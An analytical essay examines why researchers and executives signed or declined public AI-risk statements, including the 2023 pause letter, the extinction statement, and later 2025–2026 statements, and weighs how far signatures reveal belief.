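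Peng Zhang, chief executive of the Chinese developer z.AI, is an exception to the pattern of leaders not signing. The institute counts him among the signatories of the superintelligence statement, although a prohibition would presumably cover his own company. A commercial reason not to sign evidently doesn't stop everyone.

Some people avoid their employer's reaction by leaving before they speak out. Hinton said he quit Google in May 2023 so he could speak more freely about the dangers of AI, and he signed the extinction statement the same month. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning, which Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. According to Marcus, people then attacked Coxon's reputation by spreading falsehoods about how long he had worked at Anthropic, and one thread portrayed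 him as a Democratic operative without real evidence. Marcus disagrees with much of what Coxon said, which makes his account of the attacks more credible than a supporter's would be.

Hubinger posted about a 10 percent chance of extinction in a reply supporting Coxon, while still working at Anthropic. This suggests that how much trouble a person gets into for speaking out depends on exactly what they say. An employee of a company that discusses catastrophic risk in its own publications can probably say that AI might kill everyone without much trouble, but may get into more trouble for saying that the company itself is reckless.

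Signing can also bring rewards. Cheryl Rofer, a retired nuclear scientist, dismissed the extinction statement as "a 'look at me' by software people", in Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023). A signer might want attention, but that can't explain much about the less famous names, since few readers get that far down a list. Signers can also have a commercial interest in the more demanding texts. After Musk signed the pause letter, reports emerged that he was backing a competitor to ChatGPT, as the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) noted. A six-month halt at the leading companies would have helped a late entrant. Musk had warned about AI for years before that, so the timing doesn't prove why he signed, but his case shows that demanding a pause isn't always against a signer's interest.

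Funding is the hardest of these to trace. A nonprofit that criticises an AI company might lose donors who own shares in it, and an academic group might lose early access to its models. Even without a threat from the company, a director with ten salaries to pay could foresee such a loss, decide not to sign and never tell anyone why.

### Private support without a signature

If the drawbacks of signing matter, some people should agree with a statement in private but not sign it. Hendrycks has said twice that such people exist. In May 2023 he described the extinction statement as a "coming-out" for industry leaders who until then had voiced their concerns only in private, and told Roose that many more people would express such concerns privately. There was good evidence for at least part of this claim, because hundreds of them signed the statement that day.

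In November 2026 Hendrycks claimed that some AI safety groups privately backed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic unsafe, but were afraid to sign it. In terms of the model, the request reached these groups and they accepted the text, but the likely consequences of signing deterred them. If he is right, their absence from the list is not evidence against the statement, and it is rather worrying that groups that are supposed to scrutinise AI companies are afraid to criticise one publicly.

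Hendrycks named no groups, though, so nobody else can check his claim. He is also not a neutral observer. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, says that the center led the statement, and the contact addresses on the statement's website belong to the center. The center's press release from the day of publication, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), describes its role more modestly, saying that it "joined" a coalition in signing. TIME's 2023 profile *Dan Hendrycks* also describes him as an adviser to Musk's company xAI, a competitor of Anthropic. None of this makes the claim false. An organiser is the person most likely to hear from groups that are afraid to sign, but also has an obvious reason to want the support to look wider than the list of signatories.

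"We're with you, but we can't sign" is a polite way of saying no. Some groups that told Hendrycks this may have been frightened, while others may have disliked the wording, doubted that attacking one company would help, or wanted to stay on good terms with him. An organiser would have trouble telling these reasons apart, and so would anyone relying on the organiser's account.

Fear also can't have been universal. The leaders of several AI safety organisations did sign, and Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, found prominent figures who were willing to break with Anthropic openly. One of them, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, told her that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to "get everyone killed". Adler spoke under his own name, but his claim about other researchers has the same weakness as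 Hendrycks's, because those researchers are anonymous and their number is vague.

Some groups probably were afraid. The number is unknown, and it matters a lot whether Hendrycks heard from two groups or twenty. Someone with no part in the statement could find out how many by confidentially polling the organisations he approached. Letting people sign without publishing their names, as the pacing statement did, also helps, though an organisation can't easily hide among thousands of others.

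### Are the executives' warnings marketing?

With hidden support, people believe more than they sign. Critics of the AI companies suspect that executives do the reverse, signing warnings they don't much believe or signing for reasons unrelated to belief. Critics already had this suspicion when the extinction statement came out. The Los Angeles Times quoted its technology columnist Brian Merchant, who had written two months earlier that "apocalyptic doomsaying" serves the marketing strategy of someone in Altman's position.

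*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) distinguishes several versions of the theory and argues against all of them. In one, warnings of danger advertise the product, because an AI that could kill everyone must also be capable enough to do office work. In another, talk of extinction distracts from present harms such as plagiarism. In the most popular version, companies seek regulatory capture, persuading a government to write rules that favour them. If AI is terribly dangerous, the government might let only a few large, trusted companies build it. The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz suspected something like this in 2023, and the Los Angeles Times compared it with social media companies that had asked for regulation and then had a say in writing the laws.

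The first of Alexander's three replies is that experts with no ties to the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half gave at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the companies invented the worry, but it is less useful for judging one executive, who could share the fear or merely exploit it.

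His second reply is that the heads of the companies were giving the same warnings before they had companies. Even a hostile account, Richard Seymour's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026), agrees that such fears were part of the justification for founding OpenAI in 2015, years before ChatGPT. That is strong evidence against the idea that somebody made up the warnings to sell a product. Seymour draws a different conclusion, which could also be true, that the companies have always used the danger as an excuse for building AI, arguing that if conscientious people don't develop it, worse people will.

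The third reply is that a plot like this would be stupid. Warnings of extinction are a strange way to win over the public, regulators or courts, and Hiscott and Hendrycks report that AI companies now face lawsuits over loss of control. This reply seems the weakest of the three, because companies sometimes adopt bad strategies, and such a plot may have looked clever in 2023 even if it looks foolish in 2026.

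The three replies don't refute the better versions of the marketing theory, because those versions don't accuse anyone of lying. Seymour doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say. He calls their warnings "criti-hype", a term that Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for criticism that both feeds hype and feeds on it. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, similarly argues that a warning can be both alarmist and advertising, "intentional or not". Alexander is arguing about what the executives intend, while Seymour and Serazio are arguing mostly about what the warnings do, so they disagree less than one would expect from their titles.

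To estimate expert opinion from executives' signatures, we need to know whether they would have signed even if they had thought the risk was small. Selective endorsement is weak evidence either way. Natasha Lomas, a journalist quoted by Salon, complained that the extinction statement called on policymakers to reduce risk but did not call for a pause, which might have frozen OpenAI's lead. A cynic would expect executives to sign only the text that requires no sacrifice from them. So would someone who thinks the executives are sincere about the risk but believe that a company that stops alone will be overtaken. Both explanations predict the same pattern, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

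Evidence helps us choose between the two readings only if it is more probable on one than on the other. Actions that cost money are the obvious place to look for it. Coxon gave up his job to deliver his warning, in which he wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He had spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, so he has some idea of how people there talk, and he no longer had an employer to please. His warning is decent evidence of what his former colleagues believe, but weaker evidence about chief executives, whom he may have known only slightly. OpenAI paused its own model training after the July 2026 breach, according to Altman in Axios. A pause takes time that a company could have spent getting ahead, but a company that cared only about its reputation and security would probably have paused for a while too.

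Another test is whether executives give the same message to audiences with different interests. Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market flotation warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan reports. This supports the sincere reading, though less than it seems to, because lawyers encourage companies to list every conceivable risk in a prospectus so that investors can't sue later for being misled. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #192*, also found it revealing how the filing's message to investors differed from the company's other rhetoric. Internal messages that nobody expected to become public would be better evidence, and lawsuits sometimes reveal them.

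A company's record on binding rules may be the most practical test, since an executive who fears a catastrophe should want limits on every company, including their own. The Center for AI Safety alleges that Anthropic fails this test. *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) lists among the charges that the company lobbied to weaken AI safety bills and that in February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. In response, an Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company aims for a "race to the top", in which a careful company succeeds commercially and makes others compete on safety.

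The two charges don't deserve equal weight. Dropping a promise to stop unilaterally is consistent with the pacing statement, whose signers say that no company can safely slow down by itself, so a sincere executive might well do it. Lobbying against rules that would bind every company is harder to reconcile with sincere fear, unless the rules were badly designed. Judging that would require comparing, bill by bill, the changes the company requested from legislators with what it had said publicly about the danger.

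## Why did signers say they signed?

Signatures are weak evidence of what people believe. In spring 2023, a few weeks after the pause letter came out, two undergraduates at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked some of its early signers about their views. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reports that almost none of the signers they heard from had much hope of a pause, and that only a few were mainly concerned about extinction. For the later statements, the evidence is what signers chose to publish. It is patchier, but it includes 70 short comments and one surprising admission.

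### Early signers of the pause letter

The students emailed the first hundred signers with public addresses. They also emailed nearly every early signer at MIT, because they could be sure the MIT addresses worked. They sent 143 emails, received 37 replies and spoke to 21 people. The respondents came from five continents and included retired academics, law professors and chief executives.

The students asked signers for half an hour to discuss the letter, how far they agreed with it, and the state and future of AI. Signers with less time could fill in one of two forms. Both had the same ten statements to rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), including "I believe that an AI Moratorium is necessary" and "I believe that an AI Moratorium will happen". Other statements covered whether the letter reflected the signer's own thoughts, whether signers largely agreed with one another,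 and whether AGI was likely within a lifetime. The longer form also had open questions, such as what made the person sign and what made them nervous about AI.

Few respondents said they had signed because they agreed with all or even most of the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the letter's request and its reasons were wrong, and one anonymous signer hadn't read the whole text. More typically, Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in South Africa, had weighed the letter up and found that, on average, it matched his beliefs.

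Respondents were divided on whether a pause was necessary. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, thought it would be wise to give everybody "a chance to breathe a bit", while others thought a six-month pause was the wrong step. James Koppel, a software researcher, went well beyond the letter in thinking that nothing more powerful than GPT-4 was safe to develop. He thought even a 1 percent chance of wiping out humanity was reason enough not to build such a system.

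Hardly anyone thought a pause was likely. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that any signer had expected one. Even Max Tegmark, who runs the Future of Life Institute and organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) six months later that he had not expected it to stop companies working towards more powerful models.

These remarks about expectations deserve some suspicion. Most of the interviews took place a month or more after publication, when no pause seemed likely, and it is easy to say "I never thought it would work" about a request that is failing. The forms don't solve this problem, since they recorded what people believed about a moratorium at that point, which may differ from what they had believed when they signed. But the signers' other motives make sense only if they didn't expect a pause, which is some reason to believe the remarks.

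Signers wanted attention from three audiences, which explains how someone can reject nearly every line of a letter and still sign it. Some hoped to give developers an excuse to be careful. Reiner thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for caution, and that they had probably slowed down a little. Others wanted to reach governments. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, said, "A thousand signatures won't make a difference. Regulators will." Others, including Vardi, wanted the public to take notice. He valued the letter as the first public statement from many technology leaders that AI is too important to leave to the free market.

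### Which risks the early signers named

Nearly all the interviewees' worries stemmed from companies quickly releasing systems whose inner workings nobody understood. Winfield called this "just bad engineering". The interviewees differed over what would go wrong as a result.

Job losses seem to have come up most often. The students write in the full paper that most interviewees mentioned them, but in the summary they published in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, they describe interviewees as "universally concerned" about them. Interviewees also often mentioned misinformation, fraud, emotional attachment to chatbots, and the growing power of a few companies. Phillip Isola of MIT worried most about weapons. Very few interviewees mentioned the environment.

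Only "a few" signers shared the concern about existential risk that the students saw in the letter, and a large majority did not foresee its apocalyptic scenarios. Will Knight reported the finding in Wired, writing that "relatively few were actually worried about AI posing a looming threat to humanity" (quoted in MIT News).

However, none of the ten statements on the forms is about extinction. The closest is that unintentionally misaligned AI is a greater concern than maliciously applied AI, and people could agree with that while thinking both problems minor. When asked what made them nervous, a signer with a p(doom) of 5 percent could easily have talked about jobs. The fact that few named extinction therefore reflects what was on people's minds, but is little evidence of the probabilities they would have given if asked.

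Three in ten early signers of the pause letter went on to sign the extinction statement, which is a useful check on the interviews. One who signed both, Andrew Barto, talked in his interview about propaganda, untested products and systems that pursue a badly specified goal. The last of these is a standard argument for existential risk, though Barto presented it as an engineering problem. Either the interviewees were less worried about extinction than other early signers, or quite a few people will sign a statement about extinction when extinction isn't their main concern.

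The replies can't establish how signers as a whole viewed the letter. Only a quarter of the people contacted replied. Those contacted were already an unusual group of prominent early signers with public email addresses, disproportionately from MIT. Signers with reservations may have been especially keen to explain them, while those who agreed with every word had less to add, which would exaggerate disagreement with the letter. But busy signers who barely cared may also have ignored the email, which would understate it. The students describe the sample as exceptionally small and biased.

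Struckman and Kupiec did the survey in about three weeks for a course on applying data science and AI, and the paper had not been peer reviewed. They grouped the answers themselves, and their discussion uses words like "several" and "many" more than counts. They also quote at length Yu-Ting Kuo, a former Microsoft vice president who, as they disclose, had not signed the letter. Every interviewee read and approved the way the paper represents them, which makes misquotation unlikely but also gave people a chance to tone down anything awkward. The study is good evidence that early signers had very different reasons, but it doesn't reliably show how common each reason was.

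### A signer who did not believe in the risk of extinction

The Center for AI Safety published the names of the extinction statement's signers but not their individual reasons. In the preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*, the center says that voicing concerns about the most severe risks can be difficult and that the statement is meant to overcome this obstacle. Hendrycks compared the discussion he wanted with the one nuclear scientists had before the atomic bomb existed. But signers didn't necessarily share the organiser's purpose, as the security expert Bruce Schneier showed within two days.

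Schneier wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023), after seeing the headlines, that he does not think AI poses a risk of human extinction. He had taken the statement to mean that AI belongs in the same category as pandemics and nuclear weapons, as "a risk worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over". He considered spending as much effort on AI as on future pandemics "a really low bar". He admitted that he should have paid attention to the word "extinction" and concluded that he should learn not to sign group statements.

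Schneier had already publicly expressed the view he says he was endorsing. Although he had a motive to distance himself from the press coverage, his account is therefore unlikely to be an excuse he thought of later. In the same post, he quotes his 2018 book, in which he said he was less worried about AI and saw the fear of it more as a mirror of society than as a forecast. In a conference talk the month before he signed, he also listed AI, alongside nuclear weapons and synthetic biology, as a technology that could have catastrophic consequences because institutions are too weak to govern it.

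A signature doesn't prove that a person's p(doom) is above some threshold, however low, because people may not accept the sentence they sign. Schneier missed the most important word in a single sentence, and misunderstandings could be more common with longer texts.

It isn't clear how many other signers resemble Schneier, who does not think extinction is a real possibility. He agreed with Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, who suspected in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) that most signatories think runaway AI is some way off and will require a major scientific advance. But this is three critics' guess about other people's beliefs, and someone could share that view of the timing and still think extinction is a real possibility.

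### Seventy comments on the pacing statement

Signers of the pacing statement could add a public comment, and 70 of the 1,134 signers in the first-day copy (6 percent) had done so. They wrote on or before the day of publication, so they had little chance to adjust their reasons to the public reaction, unlike Schneier or the students' interviewees. The table sorts the comments by the main reason each person gives.

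| Main reason | Comments | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress or competition is too fast | 19 | 27% | Max Kaufmann (Anthropic) is "quite scared of the pace of progress" |
| Keeping an option open | 15 | 21% | Danny Sawyer (Google) wants any slowdown planned before a crisis |
| Lack of oversight | 13 | 19% | Francesca Surraco (Anthropic) wants binding regulation now |
| Survival, or permanent loss of human control | 7 | 10% | Elizabeth Edwards-Appell (Anthropic) calls building uncontrolled superhuman AI "suicidal" |
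| Misuse | 4 | 6% | An anonymous Meta employee fears attacks on hospitals |
| General support, or no clear reason | 12 | 17% | Ali Egal (Anthropic): "Think of all we love" |

Sorting the comments took some judgement, because many people give more than one reason. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, mentions misuse, loss of safety margins and a possible indefinite ban on AI development. His comment counts under "keeping an option open" because he argues for being able to act at short notice. At least six people outside the survival row also mention catastrophe or loss of control, so a looser definition would nearly double that row. Even so, most commenters don't say that AI might kill everyone. The largest group worries about speed and competition, often without saying what the speed will lead to.

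Signers who don't mention extinction don't necessarily think it's unlikely. The statement doesn't mention it, so they have no particular reason to bring it up, and they may be reluctant to because colleagues and managers can read the comments. The organisers also had some influence over which reasons visitors saw first. *Pacing the Frontier* displays five comments directly under the statement, all from senior researchers, and none mentions extinction. Leo Gao's much starker comment comes further down, at the top of the full list.

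The people who commented are not typical signers either. The 62 signers from Meta wrote 14 of the 70 comments, commenting at more than five times the rate of signers from Anthropic. Only 5 of the 267 anonymous signers left a comment, compared with 65 of the 867 named ones. If people chose anonymity because they feared trouble at work, the most nervous signers are largely missing from the table.

### Gao and Ball

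The two signers whose reasons differ most are both at OpenAI. Gao describes the world as locked in a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion, or runaway self-improvement. "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race," he writes. Dean Ball, in a post included in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, says he does not know "whether or when it may be necessary" to slow AI development, but that it would be negligent not to have a plan for doing so.

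Gao wants the tools so that governments and companies can use them. Ball wants them in case they are needed, which does not require expecting that they will be. Both positions are consistent with the statement.

Many other signers seem to agree with Ball. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic doesn't think the current pace is dangerous yet, but calls having the option to slow down "a no-brainer". Dawn Song of Meta warns that deliberate pacing is potentially extreme, may never be necessary and could do more harm than good if done badly. An OpenAI employee who posts as viemccoy is "not in favor of stopping" and promises to fight any permanent pause. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Fortune (2026) that many of the signers he had spoken to "don't want a pause".

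Others are closer to Gao. David Clyde, who trains models at OpenAI, fears every path he can see that doesn't include a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Luke Bennett of Anthropic thinks there is "nothing to lose from collectively slowing down". These signers would disagree widely about whether the US government should use the tools if it had them tomorrow.

### Agreement without shared reasons

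The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls agreements like the one between Gao and Ball "incompletely theorized." In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, Sunstein (1995) argues that courts often avoid deep disputes by agreeing on the outcome of a case and a fairly narrow explanation for it, while leaving the fundamental principles open. Two judges might agree that a city must allow a particular protest march, one because she thinks free speech protects democracy and the other because he thinks it is a natural right. Sunstein suggests that people who disagree about something abstract can try to agree on something more particular.

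In a later essay, *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, Sunstein (2007) distinguishes agreements on particular practices, such as the one between these judges, from agreements on abstract formulations. People who disagree about which speech the law should protect can still write "freedom of speech" into a constitution.

The pacing statement fits the idea best. Gao and Ball accept the same request for different reasons, and neither has to convince the other. But the request is less specific than a court's ruling. Lauren Deason of Meta signed but noted that "much more clarity will be needed" about what the ability to pace AI development means. Once work on the tools begins, the signers may find they wanted different ones. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wants the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advance, whereas Michael Thiessen of Google wants to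 work with China. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines worries about any mechanism that puts control of AI in a few hands.

The extinction statement is closer to an agreement on an abstract formulation, because it leaves open how large the risk is and what to do about it. Schneier didn't share even this looser agreement. He rejected the statement's claim that AI could cause extinction, so he was mistaken about what he had agreed to.

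The pause letter fits Sunstein's account of judges worst. His judges agree on the result, but Baeza-Yates thought the letter asked for the wrong thing, and Vardi disagreed with most of it. They shared with the other signers a general wish for AI companies to slow down and a belief that publishing the letter would do some good, which amounts to agreement on a tactic. A reader who counted Baeza-Yates as a supporter of a six-month pause would be wrong, even though he signed a letter calling for one.

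In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) recommended incompletely theorized agreements for AI policy two years before the pause letter. They wanted researchers focused on present harms and those focused on long-term dangers to cooperate on policies that both groups support. They also warned that such agreements are brittle, because people who never discussed their reasons don't know when they will stop agreeing. An early agreement may also cut short a debate that would have led to a better policy. And if the text is too vague, people may agree only on the wording. To address these problems, they recommend staying close to concrete policies.

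The pacing statement is more concrete than a list of principles, but I expect the brittleness to show as soon as anyone proposes an actual slowdown.

### When to believe an explanation

Schneier explained that he signed a statement about extinction without believing in the risk, and Vardi explained that he signed a letter he mostly rejected. One honest explanation is enough to show that such a combination of views is possible, but not how common it is. Measuring that would take a survey of a random sample of signers, with questions about probability and policy as well as motives.

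Explanations are more convincing when the signer had said the same thing before signing. Gao's explanation meets this standard about as well as Schneier's, since Gao had already signed the superintelligence statement. Admissions that make the signer look bad are also fairly credible. A signer gains little by admitting they didn't read the whole letter, and Swante Scholz of Google took a risk by writing, under a real name, that "my company is contributing" to a race that makes catastrophe more likely.

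There is more reason to suspect public relations when an explanation suits the signer's employer. OpenAI, for example, endorsed the pacing statement by saying that the world may need to slow AI "at some point in the future", which commits the company to nothing today. Employees who describe the statement as merely keeping an option open give much the same reason. Many of them probably mean it, and *Pacing the Frontier* notes that all comments are personal. But we can't tell from their comments whether they would still support a slowdown that cost their company money.

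The anonymous comments are useful here because they could not improve their writers' reputations. One signer from Anthropic complains that politicians still suspect the companies' claims about AI are marketing, while people inside the companies debate whether AI will advance itself beyond human control "in two years or four". Another, from Google, writes that even a very low risk would justify spending more time understanding AI, and mentions not wanting their children to be "wiped out".

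## Why did prominent researchers decline to sign?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Yann LeCun both declined to sign the pause letter. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has warned about AI for two decades, thought its proposal was far too weak. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote on Twitter that he disagreed with its premise. Anyone counting the famous names missing from the letter would group the two together, although few people in the field disagree more about the danger.

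A missing signature is weak evidence of anything if the person never explained it, so only researchers who gave their reasons publicly are considered here. Most of their reasons fall into five groups: the premise is false, the demand is too weak, the demand is too strong or can't work, the text draws attention away from present harms, or the organiser isn't trustworthy. Anyone could sign the pause letter or the superintelligence statement, so people who publicly rejected either one had in effect declined to sign it, even if nobody had invited them.

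| Person and text | False premise | Too weak | Too strong or unworkable | Present harms | Distrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun, pause letter | Main | | | | |
| Yudkowsky, pause letter | | Main | | | |
| Sam Altman, pause letter | | | Main | | |
| Henry Kautz, pause letter | | | Main | | |
| Scott Aaronson, pause letter | Also | | Main | | |
| Margaret Mitchell, pause letter | Also | | Also | Main | Also |
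| Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, pause letter | Also | | Also | Main | |
| Dean Ball, superintelligence statement | Also | | Main | | |

Choosing a main reason took some judgement, especially for Mitchell, who had four.

### Too little, or based on a mistake

Yudkowsky set out his position in Time magazine a week after the date on the letter. According to Aaronson's *If AI scaling is to be shut down* (2023), Yudkowsky wanted to halt all AI scaling, with military strikes on data centres if necessary, until researchers solved the alignment problem of making an AI reliably do what people intend. He wrote that the world was "past the point of playing political chess about a six-month moratorium".

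Yudkowsky declined to sign even though he thought a six-month pause would be better than nothing. Others with similar views make the opposite choice. Nate Soares, who works with Yudkowsky at MIRI, signed the superintelligence statement in 2025 although he would have written a different one. According to Mowshowitz, Soares wanted to avoid the "narcissism of small differences". Whether someone signs a text they find too weak therefore depends partly on what they think a signature is for. Yudkowsky treated it as an endorsement of the whole text, while Soares was content to support the general direction.

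LeCun's objection is harder to interpret because it was so short. The pause letter has several premises, including that AI systems are becoming competitive with humans and that the labs are in a race nobody can control. LeCun had been arguing for months that large language models were a detour on the way to human-level AI, so he was probably disputing the claim about human-competitive systems. Changing the length of the pause or better defining what to pause would not persuade someone with that objection.

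### Where the pause would begin and end

Altman complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", but he did sign the extinction statement. In *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, Meyer (2023) remarked that this statement hardly has more nuance in its 22 words, but that it "gets rid of that contentious pause business altogether".

Altman's wording implies that he could have accepted a pause on something. His complaint was convenient for the head of the company with the most to lose, but he had a point. Mitchell, a prominent critic of the AI companies, had nearly opposite interests but found the same gap in the letter, saying it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4".

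In a comment under Aaronson's post, the computer scientist Henry Kautz called it "wishful thinking" that a government moratorium would stop at six months or apply only to language models. He expected AI research in the United States and Europe to lose its funding for years while China carried on. This prediction is about politics and doesn't depend on how dangerous AI is. Someone with a high p(doom) could share it, though they might think a moratorium was worth the lost research.

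Mowshowitz, who is very worried about extinction, also declined to sign, though he was at first happy that the letter existed. By October 2025 he thought that reaction had been a mistake, because opponents had spent years using the letter "as a club" against anyone who raised the dangers of advanced AI, assuming they all wanted a pause. He also thought the letter had weakened the extinction statement.

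### Objections from researchers whom the letter cited

The letter's drafters cited 12 pieces of research, and Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* (2023) reported that four of the researchers were unhappy to be cited. Three of them, Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, had co-written "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a well-known 2021 paper on the risks of large language models. Mitchell had overseen ethical AI research at Google. Bender called some of the letter's claims "unhinged".

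Mitchell said that the letter treated questionable ideas as given and set priorities that benefit the Future of Life Institute's supporters. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she told Reuters. In a joint reply, Mitchell and her co-authors on the paper blamed the harms of AI on the people and companies deploying it, and asked for regulation that enforces transparency and protects workers from exploitation.

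Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, the fourth researcher, objected for a different reason. Her cited paper argues that AI in its present form could already influence decisions about climate change, nuclear war and other existential threats. She accepts that AI bears on existential risk, but disagrees that it must first become much more capable. "AI does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks," she said. She would be hard to classify in a survey that sorted researchers into those worried about present harms and those worried about existential risk.

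Tegmark replied for the institute that when it cites people, "we claim they're endorsing that sentence", not the whole letter. That is a fair rule for citation, but it works badly for the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, which the letter cites for the claim that AI systems with human-competitive intelligence can pose profound risks. "Stochastic Parrots" argues that language models string together likely sequences of words without understanding them, so its authors would not have endorsed even that sentence.

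Some researchers cited in the letter opposed it, but Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, who was also cited, stood by its contents.

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the most systematic case about present harms in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. They argued that each danger in the letter corresponds to a real problem that the letter overlooks. The signers warned of a flood of machine-made propaganda, for example, while Narayanan and Kapoor were more worried about people trusting chatbots that give wrong answers. The signers also feared that AI would replace all jobs, but Narayanan and Kapoor expected it to shift power from workers to companies. They doubted that a moratorium would suit a technology that many groups would soon be able to build.

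Few researchers declined only because they distrusted the organiser. The Musk Foundation is a major donor to the institute, and some critics suspected that Elon Musk wanted to hold back a competitor. Tegmark called this suspicion "quite hilarious" and said Musk had played no part in the drafting. Dori-Hacohen instead distrusted Musk as a signer. She found it "pretty rich" that he had signed a warning about propaganda after reports that misinformation had increased on Twitter under his ownership. Twitter was also about to charge researchers for access to its data, which she said had directly affected her laboratory.

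Changing the demand would not have satisfied these critics. The extinction statement contained no demand, and Bender rejected it too, tweeting that people should worry about the real harms that companies do in the name of AI, "not abt Skynet".

### Scott Aaronson, who declined one text and signed the next

Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas, was spending the year at OpenAI to work on the theory of AI safety when the pause letter appeared. He presumed that OpenAI was its main target, and said he was answering strictly for himself. He found the case for extreme caution "far from absurd" and could imagine advanced AI needing the same sort of safeguards as nuclear weapons. A single major tragedy caused by a generative AI model might have been enough for him to support a pause. Before joining, he had four questions for the signers:

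1. Would the same reasoning have paused the printing press, radio or the internet?
2. Why six months, and not six weeks or six years?
3. How would anyone know when it was safe to resume?
4. Had the signer been ridiculing GPT as unimpressive until the week before, and if so, how could it now be an existential danger?

A friend in academic AI, long sceptical of AI doom, gave Aaronson one answer to the second question. The friend said that GPT-4's release had made researchers' papers on the safety of ChatGPT obsolete within months, and that he had signed because he didn't want that to happen again. Aaronson drily concluded that six months might not save civilisation but was just long enough to get papers into conferences.

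Aaronson thought Yudkowsky's supporters could answer all four questions easily. They would say that AI differs from the printing press because it could become to us what we are to orangutans, and that a six-month pause is far too short but better than nothing. They would let scaling resume when people understand their AIs deeply enough to explain mathematically why they won't do anything bad, and they would say GPT-4 is frightening because it is so impressive. Aaronson therefore found the more extreme proposal more coherent than the moderate one, which is another reason not to rank the statements from mild to strong.

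Aaronson didn't accept Yudkowsky's conclusion, though. The story that begins with training GPT-5 and ends with everyone's death had "a few too many gaps" for him. He could just as easily complete a story in which GPT-5 saves the world, and he couldn't see why the first was a thousand or a million times likelier. One of his readers pointed out that Yudkowsky doesn't need such lopsided odds, since even a 50 percent chance of extinction would justify his plan. That logic is right, but Aaronson's own estimate seems to have been far below 50 percent. In the Alignment Forum discussion *Statement on AI Extinction*, a commenter reported that he had just given an estimate of 2 percent.

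In May, Aaronson signed the extinction statement, which contained nothing he had objected to in March. It doesn't call for a pause, so his questions about how long a pause should last and when it should end don't apply. His question about the printing press doesn't apply either, because the statement ranks AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and nobody would rank the printing press with those. His fourth question was about people who signed a warning while belittling the technology, which is harder to do, at least knowingly, when the warning is about extinction.

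His estimate of the risk may not have changed either, since someone who puts it at 2 percent can rank AI as a global priority and still want better answers before halting a useful technology. This is inferred from his objections to the pause letter, and the 2 percent figure is second-hand.

Loyalty to his employer could also explain Aaronson's two choices, which were the same as Altman's. As an academic on leave at OpenAI, he might well have hesitated to sign a letter against the company. However, he wrote that some people at OpenAI had "forcefully advocated slowing down", and his objections are specific enough to account for both decisions. Loyalty explains his choices only if he would have signed the pause letter, despite his unanswered questions, had he stayed in Texas.

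### Dean Ball and the superintelligence statement

In October 2025, Ball, a policy writer and former White House adviser, published the best-known criticism of the superintelligence statement, calling the statement counterproductive and silly. He argued that a prohibition on superintelligence has to bind everyone in the world, because otherwise somebody will build it soon after it becomes possible. He thought that binding everyone would take a global organisation with essentially unchecked power, which he considered worse than the danger of superintelligence. He wrote that a sentence spelling this out "would not feel nice to sign".

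Mowshowitz collected several replies from the statement's defenders. The writer Scott Alexander thought people can first establish that they share a goal before working out how to reach it. He also questioned whether even the plan Ball feared would be worse than doing nothing. Tegmark pointed out that campaigners rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour laws are far easier to implement.

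Tegmark's comparison shows that people can demand a ban before defining its terms, but it doesn't address enforcement. A law that stops most child labour does most of the good it was meant to do, whereas a ban on superintelligence may achieve very little if it stops every developer except one. Tegmark later proposed a way around the definition problem, according to *Should We Ban Artificial Superintelligence?*, a write-up of his debate with Ball. Regulators would require developers to show that a system won't cause particular harms, and wouldn't need to decide whether it counts as superintelligent. His proposal doesn't settle who would make every country adopt such standards.

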